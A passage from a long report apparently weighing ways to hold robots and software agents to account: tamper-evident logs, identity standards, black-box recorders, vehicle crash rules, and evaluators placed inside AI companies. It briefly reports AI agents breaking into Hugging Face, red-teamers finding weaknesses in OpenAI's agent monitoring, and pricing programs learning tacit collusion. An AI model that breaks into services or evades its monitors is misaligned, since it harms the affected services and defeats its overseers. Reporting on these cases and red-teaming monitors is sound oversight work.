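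To confirm that record 40 belongs to a chain of a million records, the pharmacy would need all the later records, including other customers' orders. A Merkle tree avoids this. The warehouse hashes each record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root.

With eight records, the warehouse can prove that record 3 is in the tree by supplying three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The pharmacy hashes record 3 itself, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result matches the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and does not include anyone else's order.

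A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order, so the tree can serve as an append-only log. The log's owner could still cheat by keeping two trees and showing one root to the pharmacy and another to a regulator, so those who rely on the log have to compare the roots they receive. The method already works at a large scale on the web, where public logs list the certificates that prove a website's identity. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in these logs since 2018.

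### Attestation and receipts

A log can show that a record existed by a certain time but not which program produced it, so attestation is used to identify the program. When a warehouse robot's controller starts up, a protected chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the software cannot read. A verifier, possibly at another company, compares the hash with a list of approved versions and issues a signed result, which the warehouse company attaches to the robot's records.

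Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow weaker forms, down to a company merely signing its own statement. If the hardware evidence is missing, they would allow its absence to be recorded, because an auditor may want to know that too.

The last piece is the receipt, a signed confirmation that an outside log returns when the warehouse company submits a record. It includes the record's place in the tree. The company can send the receipt to the pharmacy with the message that the parcel is packed, and the pharmacy can check the receipt months later without the warehouse's help.

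Now suppose the customer opens the parcel and finds 10 mg tablets. The customer's signed request, the pharmacy's picking order and the warehouse company's record of receiving that order all specify 5 mg, and all three have receipts from before the complaint. These shared records show that the instructions were correct when they reached the warehouse, which narrows the search to one company. The search can continue in that company's internal trace, which in the earlier example showed shelf 14C turning into 14G. A later section examines whether such methods find the faulty step in practice.

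### The proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind, of the telecommunications company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, begin with a similar case. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

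In this design, each participant records its own conduct. The user's side records interactions, such as prompts and approvals. Agents record their actions and the authority they delegate. Outside services record each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reports sending. Permission changes have their own record type.

An audit context travels with every request and links these records. It contains the trace and parent identifiers used in ordinary distributed tracing, plus the current agent's identity, the party it acts for, the delegation chain and the state of its permissions. Programs could carry it in web request headers or inside OAuth tokens. An auditor collects the records afterwards and follows the identifiers, so nobody has to assemble the trail centrally while the work goes on.

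An auditing service stores the records, obtains attestations and submits important records to an outside log before they leave the place where they were created, or as soon as there is a connection. The draft proposes that this service be independent of the agent, because an agent's record of itself is useful to its operator but cannot bind the operator in a dispute. It also describes a cheaper arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in the operators, but each would have a copy of the other's records.

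The design is meant for reconstructing events afterwards, and the draft does not cover live intervention. It lists failures that the design cannot handle: a service that refuses to record its side of events, collusion among operators in every role, and a model that pursues the wrong aims. The draft presents sample records with provisional field names and reports no trial, so it gives no evidence of how much the system would cost to run or how often it would resolve a dispute.

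In May 2026, Kühlewind submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF session that could lead to a working group. She argued that existing logs, tracing systems and permission systems each capture part of an agent's conduct, but that companies have no interoperable way to connect them. She wrote that most of the components exist, but that the records need a common data model, and web requests and perhaps OAuth tokens need a place for the audit context. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the document's public history includes no reason.

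The session took place in San Francisco in November after all. The IETF's agenda allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and draft charter, and ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. Speakers presented uses for consumers and for companies that manage cloud services. Such a session can show whether there is enough interest, but creating a working group requires a charter approved by the steering group, as Web Bot Auth obtained. Standards usually take years after that. Kühlewind and Birkholz's text is an individual draft with no formal standing, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

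### NIST and a crowd of proposals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started its work on agents with identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to software agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. NIST does not regulate agents, so these documents can influence what companies buy and build but do not oblige anyone to identify an agent.

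So many groups are now at work that compatibility has become a separate problem. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three proposals for giving agents permission, two of which were independently named AAuth. One of these, by Dick Hardt, now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The third, the AI Identity Management System, comes from an IETF group on the identity of running software.

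Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes several IETF groups that each approached agents differently, and argues for combining existing standards. This seems sensible, since much of the technology is already in use elsewhere. But the organizations involved have to agree on which standards to use. If the pharmacy's system expects one kind of delegation chain and the shopping agent sends another, the pharmacy can only turn the customer away or accept the order without checking the chain.

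### Drones that broadcast their identity

Drones are a clear example of machines with a compulsory identifier. In the United States, most drones that need registration must use Remote ID, a radio signal that works somewhat like a number plate. During flight, the drone broadcasts an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of its control station. Older drones can use an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's position. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone in range with a suitable phone and app can read it.

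The drone's signal includes an identifying number but not the owner's name. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the register that links numbers to owners and can share the details with the police. A bystander can therefore report a particular drone without learning who owns it. Chan and colleagues ask who should see an identifier, and for drones the answer differs for the number and the owner's name. A similar split could suit software agents. The pharmacy would see a number, and only an authorised investigator could look up the person.

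Pilots were supposed to comply with the rule by 16 September 2023, but add-on modules were hard to find, and the FAA held off enforcement until 16 March 2024. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the police agencies it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. The broadcasts were of little use to their officers, who also had no quick way to get drone owners' details. The FAA was developing one but had no timetable for releasing it.

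The number of pilots who comply is also hard to measure, because a receiver picks up only the drones that broadcast. An estimate needs radar, cameras or some other way to count the rest. The broadcasts can be false as well. US rules do not require a cryptographic signature on each message, so someone with a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there.

Identification rules for robots on the ground vary. Driverless cars have number plates and vehicle identification numbers like other cars. Some US states require similar identification for delivery robots. A 2017 Virginia law called for a visible plate with a unique number and the owner's name and contact details, which would let a neighbour who received the wrong parcel find out whom to call. In the same year, the European Parliament proposed that the EU register certain categories of advanced robots, but no general register followed.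 A robot arm inside a warehouse has a serial number, but usually only its manufacturer and owner can use it to identify the robot.

None of these schemes links the machine to the software instruction that directed it. The plate on the delivery robot identifies its owner, but not the pharmacy's instruction or the version of the model that chose the doorstep. Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit context could in principle provide this link if the delivery firm's software stored the instruction's trace identifier with the robot's sensor data.

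### False records and missing agents

A signature proves that a company committed itself to a record, but the record may still be false. The warehouse company could sign a statement that its robot packed 5 mg tablets when it packed 10 mg ones, and it might even believe the statement. Attestation checks the robot's software but not what is in the box, so an attested robot running approved software would still record a successful pick if someone had put the wrong box on the shelf.

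Supporters can reply that commitment still has considerable value. A company that must register its records within minutes has to decide what to write before it knows whether anyone will complain, so it can't tailor them to a dispute. To lie successfully, it must also match what the other companies recorded. This argument is strongest for handovers, where two parties with different interests see the same message. It is weakest for events that only one party observes, which include much of what a robot does. For those events, an investigator needs physical evidence, such as the parcel's weight or a label scan by the delivery firm.

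Self-hosted agents are a harder problem because anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer without attaching an identifier. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such agents bypass the companies that would apply their measures, and that a malicious person may self-host for that reason. They suggest that providers of computing power could watch for deployments large enough to need a data centre. This would miss a single agent on a laptop, which could still place fraudulent orders.

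The services that agents visit have more leverage. Chan and colleagues note that a service may reject requests whose identifier lacks certain guarantees, such as assurances about the agent's security. If pharmacies, banks and airlines all refused unidentified agents, most honest operators would adopt identifiers to keep their customers, even without a law requiring them. But an agent can operate an ordinary web browser and pass for a person. A pharmacy could keep such agents out only by demanding proof of identity from its human customers too. Refusing automated visitors could also shut out people who depend on agents, such as the person in one of Flanagan's examples who uses one to navigate websites because of a disability.

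## The case for independent investigators and mandatory recorders

When a plane crashes, a state agency leads the inquiry, not the airline. The agency takes the flight recorder, questions witnesses and publishes its findings, and the airline has to cooperate. Supporters of independent investigation want similar arrangements for robots, driverless cars and software agents. Operators' logs and signed records give an investigator evidence, but with these alone, companies still decide whether anyone explains a failure to the people it harmed.

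### The argument from aviation

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They called the device an ethical black box because they thought it unethical to leave it out. Without one, they argued, investigators could not establish why a robot had caused an accident, so nobody could be held accountable and the public would have little reason to trust robots. Winfield (2019), in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, wanted the law to require a standard recorder in all robots and some software systems.

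The proposal calls for independent investigators as well as recorders. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) attributes the safety of airliners to good design, strict certification and public investigation of accidents. It suggests that driverless cars should have an equivalent of Britain's air accident investigation agency.

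A bystander may see a robot hit someone, but can't see what its sensors registered or which command its software sent, and that information is soon lost unless a device stores it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) write in *Robot Accident Investigation* that an injured person's family would currently depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for an investigation, which the manufacturer may not have the tools to carry out.

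Independent investigators borrow their method from aviation, where safety investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat, but do not assign blame. European rules restrict the evidence from major air accident inquiries to safety purposes, so that a mechanic can admit a mistake without helping prosecutors build a case.

Their worked example is fictional. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair, falls and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot should have raised the alarm but didn't. The investigators draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. Rose remembers slipping as she reached for a high cupboard, and the investigators conclude the robot did not cause the fall. The recorder has no log of the fall, but it shows the robot kept losing its connection to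 the hub linking it to the flat's other sensors and asked aloud for help with the connection. On the housing complex's instructions, a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would have been useless anyway because it worked through the same hub.

If the robot's manufacturer had examined only its own machine, it could easily have missed the disinfectant. Winfield and colleagues note that an organisation's internal inquiries usually don't look beyond it, while a national agency can examine several organisations and the rules they work under. The wrong-medicine case needs this broader kind of investigation because the fault could lie with any of four companies.

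### What the black box stores

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a first draft of an open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. There are three types of record:

| Record | Contents | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| One description of the robot | Name, version, serial number, manufacturer, operator, person responsible | Name, manufacturer, contact details of the person responsible, recorder version |
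| One index | Number of stored records, dates and times of the oldest and newest | All of these |
| Many operating records | Motor commands and actual positions, battery, touch and distance sensors, sound, camera images, users' commands, the robot's replies, its decisions and the reasons for them | The robot's clock time |

Every record also includes its size, the time it was written and a checksum, which is a short number computed from the contents. When the memory is full, new operating records overwrite the oldest.

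The right-hand column shows that sensor readings, motor positions and decisions are all optional, so a recorder that stored only the time would comply. These fields are optional because robots differ in what they can sense, but a law based on the standard would have to specify the fields for each kind of machine. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can compute a new one, so it does not provide the protection of an append-only log.

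The suggested default is to record motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and users' commands as they occur. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel three metres between sensor readings and fifteen between pictures, and a robot arm could pick up a box and drop it between two records. At these rates, a memory that holds 400 operating records, as in the draft's example, would cover about the last eleven minutes. That is long enough to cover a collision, but too short to explain damage that a customer finds when opening a parcel the next day.

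### Three staged accidents

Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) describes model recorders that a team built for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The team then tested the idea in mock inquiries under RoboTIPS, a project at Oxford and Bristol. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot, and two investigators who had not seen it worked out the robot's part in it. The June 2023 inquiry was about a girl's distress over a toy robot dog whose behaviour had changed. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the inquiry, not the incident itself. The investigators traced the change to a software virus.

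*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the third inquiry in most detail. "Paul", a warehouse worker in a powered suit that helps him lift boxes, scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Paul later carries on alone. A box falls from his hands and hits his face, and a supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor. His manager suspects that he was upset and made a wrong movement. The suit's recorder stores twelve values once a second, covering muscle signals, the resulting decisions, and the position, force and temperature of the elbows.

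At the moment of Paul's fall, every value dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the suit had lost power, as the organisers had planned. Without the recorder, the manager's theory might well have been accepted. The investigators could not be sure what had happened in the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle readings out of the recorder.

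The investigators also found the data hard to read and wished they had an expert on exoskeletons. Rows of zeros can mean that either the robot or the recorder has failed, so they recommended a regular signal confirming that the robot is on and working. They thought they should have looked at the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

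These inquiries show that investigators can use data from a simple recorder to answer a question that witnesses can't. They do not measure how much the data helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The staged faults were also ones that sensor values reveal, such as a power cut, which is easier to see in a log than a learned model's poor judgement. A later section discusses faults of judgement.

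### Levels of transparency for different audiences

An investigator needs different information from a frightened user. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, built its standard 7001 around this difference. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which scores a system from 0 to 5 separately for each of five audiences. These are users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, the levels for two of them are roughly as follows:

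| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that can replay the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, users' commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
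| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for displaying the log |

For investigators, each level includes those below it. The team in the exoskeleton inquiry struggled to read its data and was in effect asking for level 5.

The other audiences have their own scales. A bystander is entitled first to know that the machine is a machine. A certifier starts with documents about testing and may receive source code at higher levels. Lawyers may want evidence that the manufacturer assessed the ethical risks beforehand.

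A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one audience, so a robot with a decent manual complies even without a recorder. The paper therefore calls a bare statement of compliance misleading and recommends that manufacturers publish all five scores. It leaves the target for each score to a risk assessment. In its hypothetical example, a maker of hospital cleaning robots chooses level 3 for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That reasoning would not justify stopping at level 3 for a robot arm directed by a general-purpose model.

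The IEEE published the final standard in 2021. It is voluntary, and researchers have used it too. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* followed it in deciding what the robot should tell people in an experiment.

### What the law requires of vehicles

Regulation is much further along for cars than for other robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued for a single mandatory recorder for driverless cars, but lawmakers have instead gradually imposed several separate legal duties.

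The oldest device is the event data recorder, which saves speed, braking, steering and seat-belt use around a crash. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. US rules do not require carmakers to fit one, but nearly all do, and the rules specify what those recorders must save. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, extended the required pre-crash record from five seconds to twenty and raised the recording rate from two readings a second to ten. The rule gave most carmakers until September 2027 to comply. These recorders were designed for human drivers. They store no camera images and nothing about what driving software detected. A sharp change in speed usually triggers them, so they may save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian.

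A second device records when the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, requires a data storage system for automated driving. This device records the time whenever the driving system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. A court can use these records to decide whether the person or the software was in control, but not to find out why the software braked late. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

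American regulators rely more on reports. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The amendment also removed the reporting requirement for many crashes involving driver-assistance systems in which the only serious consequence was that a vehicle had to be towed.

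Britain has gone furthest towards the aviation model. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with powers to enter premises and demand information. Under the Act, their task is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or suffers serious injury. The government has been aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

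### Cruise and the missing six metres

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

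Cruise had video and sensor data of all this. Its owners and directors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over poor internet connections and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

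Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find a plan to deceive them at the meetings. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

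The recording was complete, so a better recorder would not have helped. The regulators had no right to receive the data automatically and relied on the company's summary. Companies have a reason to say as little as possible to a regulator that can suspend their permits, which is why aviation keeps safety inquiries separate from punishment. But the threat of punishment also gives companies a reason not to lie. Britain's Act tries to address both problems, with inspectors who do not assign blame and separate criminal penalties for false information.

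### The school buses of Austin

American drivers in both directions must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped buses. On 20 November it sent Waymo a list of 19 violations since the start of the school year, some of which happened after the company had changed its software. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, gives the same figure for Austin and reports six violations in Atlanta.

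NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. According to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and concerned a fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the cars on 17 November. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, began its own investigation in Austin.

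On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened another, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

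The regulator's count shows that the update did not end the problem, but the update may still have helped. The period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it, and publicity may have led more people to report what they saw. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in each. Waymo's claim is also limited, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and decides to issue one.

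The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The federal crash-reporting order would therefore not have revealed these incidents, and event data recorders would have saved nothing. The evidence came from the cameras of a school district that neither ran nor regulated the cars. Few robots work in view of cameras owned by someone else with a direct interest in their mistakes, so a reporting duty limited to crashes will miss many warnings.

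### Software agents under the EU AI Act

No country has an accident investigation agency for software agents. The closest thing to a mandatory recorder is in the EU AI Act, which requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit, to record events automatically. Both the provider and the company that uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

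The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. Otherwise, an engineer rushing to install a fix could destroy evidence.

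These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), they will now apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Driverless cars mostly fall under separate EU vehicle rules.

Even then, many agents will remain outside these duties. An agent that reorders medicine is probably not high-risk, since shopping is not on the Act's list. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate duty. But that duty applies to the model's developer, and a small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model may be the only one with the relevant log.

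### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have no legal duty to admit investigators, but they have begun to invite them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR, the evaluation nonprofit that reviewed its security incidents, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be expert and independent, so they cannot own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

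Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. An air accident investigator would not let an airline remove findings in this way, or need the airline's invitation to investigate.

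METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of their most advanced systems, which goes further than advising them in private. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a September letter backed by deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set conditions for such placements.

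OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised.

In a test listed in METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has also investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. That investigation is the closest equivalent so far to an independent accident inquiry for software agents.

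### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inquiry also needs people inside the company who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

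The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to restrict what its staff send to outsiders, even to an evaluator it works with. OpenAI has also continued to work with METR since. But employees who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably say less to an assessor. Aviation deals with this by protecting what people tell safety investigators. An invited assessor cannot offer that protection unless the company agrees or a law provides it.

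### Government evaluators inside the companies

A draft US bill would replace the invitation with a legal duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the publication *Transformer*, describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. Congress has not passed the bill, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

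The idea has precedents. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and bank supervisors keep staff at the largest banks. A resident inspector sees ordinary operations as well as accidents, and does not have to guess which documents to request. But inspectors who spend years at one company may come to share its assumptions, so the nuclear regulator moves them between sites.

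### Two objections

Critics object that an investigation begins after somebody has been hurt. Supporters reply that serious accidents usually follow smaller failures, which is why Winfield wants investigators to study near misses. In Austin, federal agencies were examining the cars before any reported collision. One finding can also protect a whole fleet if the fix works.

The number of investigations is manageable if most of them stay small. Winfield and colleagues report that England's health service records over two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. No national agency could investigate them all. Hospitals and airlines handle most cases themselves within days or weeks and leave the few major ones to national investigators. Investigation comes too late for a disaster so large that nobody gets a second chance, and only assessment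 beforehand would help with that risk.

The other objection is that governments lack the expertise. The exoskeleton inquiry partly supports this, because capable investigators struggled with twelve columns of numbers, and an agent's trace can run to tens of thousands of words. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also warns against mistaking access to a company for a result.

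METR's three weeks at OpenAI show that outsiders with the right skills can find what a company's own staff have missed. Those skills are concentrated in a few nonprofits, which not everyone trusts. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

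Accident agencies have long worked with people who know more about a machine than they do. When the NTSB investigates a crash, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it lets manufacturers and operators contribute engineers to the fact-finding. The companies can submit their views on the cause, but the agency's staff lead the inquiry and its board decides the report's conclusions.

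## The case for AI monitors that watch interactions

Some harms never produce an accident to investigate. Suppose that the pricing programs of two neighbouring petrol stations settle on a price a few cents too high. Nobody is injured, no log contains an error, and the companies may not have broken any law. The harm comes from the way the programs respond to each other, and both may change their prices many times a day. People who favour AI monitors conclude that interactions between systems have to be watched as they happen, and that only another machine can keep up with them.

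### Petrol prices in Germany

Something like this seems to have happened at real petrol stations. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public office, which passes the prices on to websites and navigation systems. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues describes one such program, which sets a price using a station's past sales, its rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather, then adjusts itself based on the resulting sales.

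No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the economists inferred it from the prices (summarized in Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

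Stations that buy new software may also have better managers, who could raise margins (the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost) even without it. To account for this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office's decision to support the software should not depend on who manages one particular station. Using this prediction, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

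The effect depended on the neighbours. A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues compared local markets, defined by postcode:

| Stations in the local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | About 38% higher than where neither adopted |

In the last case, drivers paid about four cents more per litre. The published article found the same pattern in three-station markets, where margins rose only if all three stations adopted.

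The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits programs that learn by trial and error. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station gains little from cutting its price if its rival matches the cut at once, so neither station has much reason to cut. Economists call it tacit collusion when companies keep prices high in this way without an agreement.

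The economists may have misclassified some stations, and they could not see whether two rivals used the same supplier's software, which might have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved. In Sweden, Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had detailed information on which station used which program, and found slightly lower average margins at stations with AI pricing. But only a handful of Swedish stations used it, so the result is little evidence of what happens where every rival does.

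### What an auditor would have found

An auditor who examined one German station would have learned little. Its log would show a program that cut prices within minutes of a rival's cut, as a fiercely competitive station would. Its books might show a rising margin, but a new housing estate nearby could explain that. The problem can be seen only by comparing many towns, which the economists could do because the state had collected every station's prices.

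Testing the software might reveal more than reading the station's records. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run pricing programs against simulated rivals and flag any that punish price cuts. But a program that keeps learning may behave differently after a year in a real town than it did in the test.

The economists' data ended in 2018 and their final article appeared in 2024. A monitor connected to the same price feed could have made the same comparison every week. But the study did not test such a monitor, and a live one would have a harder task because it would have to judge each town before a year of higher margins had built up.

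### Coordination transparency

Bohr develops the general argument in an article published in the journal *AI and Society* in January 2026. Most oversight, in this account, relies on tools designed for human decisions, such as explanations of single outputs and screens that let a person approve them. When the outcome depends on how machines coordinate, these tools create "governance illusions", because the screen suggests control over something that is happening elsewhere. Bohr proposes "coordination transparency", which means observing and steering the exchanges between agents directly. It has four parts, which for petrol stations might look like this:

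- **Interaction logs** would record each price change together with the rival's change that came before it.
- **Live monitoring** would compute how quickly stations in each town match price cuts, and compare their margins with those in similar towns.
- **Intervention hooks** are built-in points where an overseer can act. One might make a pricing program wait a day before it matches a cut, so that the station that cut its price keeps some extra customers.
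- **Boundary conditions** are limits set in advance. In 2011 Austria introduced one for all petrol stations, whoever or whatever set their prices, by allowing them to raise prices only once a day, at noon.

The hooks are the hardest part to arrange across companies. Whoever holds the combined log usually has no power over either program, and each station controls only its own program. A regulator or a marketplace would have to require the hooks before anyone needed them. Bohr proposes a framework and gives no figures on how often such a monitor would be right.

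### A small interaction graph

A monitor with logs from many agents needs some way to find unusual patterns in them. One method is to draw the agents as a graph, in which each agent is a point and a line joins any two that deal with each other. Suppose that six companies each run one agent in an online marketplace. Each agent exchanges ten messages an hour with each of two partners, but the partners change overnight:

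| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that exchange messages | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F, F–A | A–B, B–C, C–A, D–E, E–F, F–D |
| Messages per agent per hour | 20 | 20 |
| Partners per agent | 2 | 2 |
| Agents whose two partners also deal with each other | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Share of A, B and C's messages that stay among the three | 50% | 100% |

If six agents exchanged messages in a ring on Monday and in two separate triangles on Tuesday, an operator that counted only its own agent's messages would notice no change in volume. A program with access to the whole message graph would detect the split immediately.

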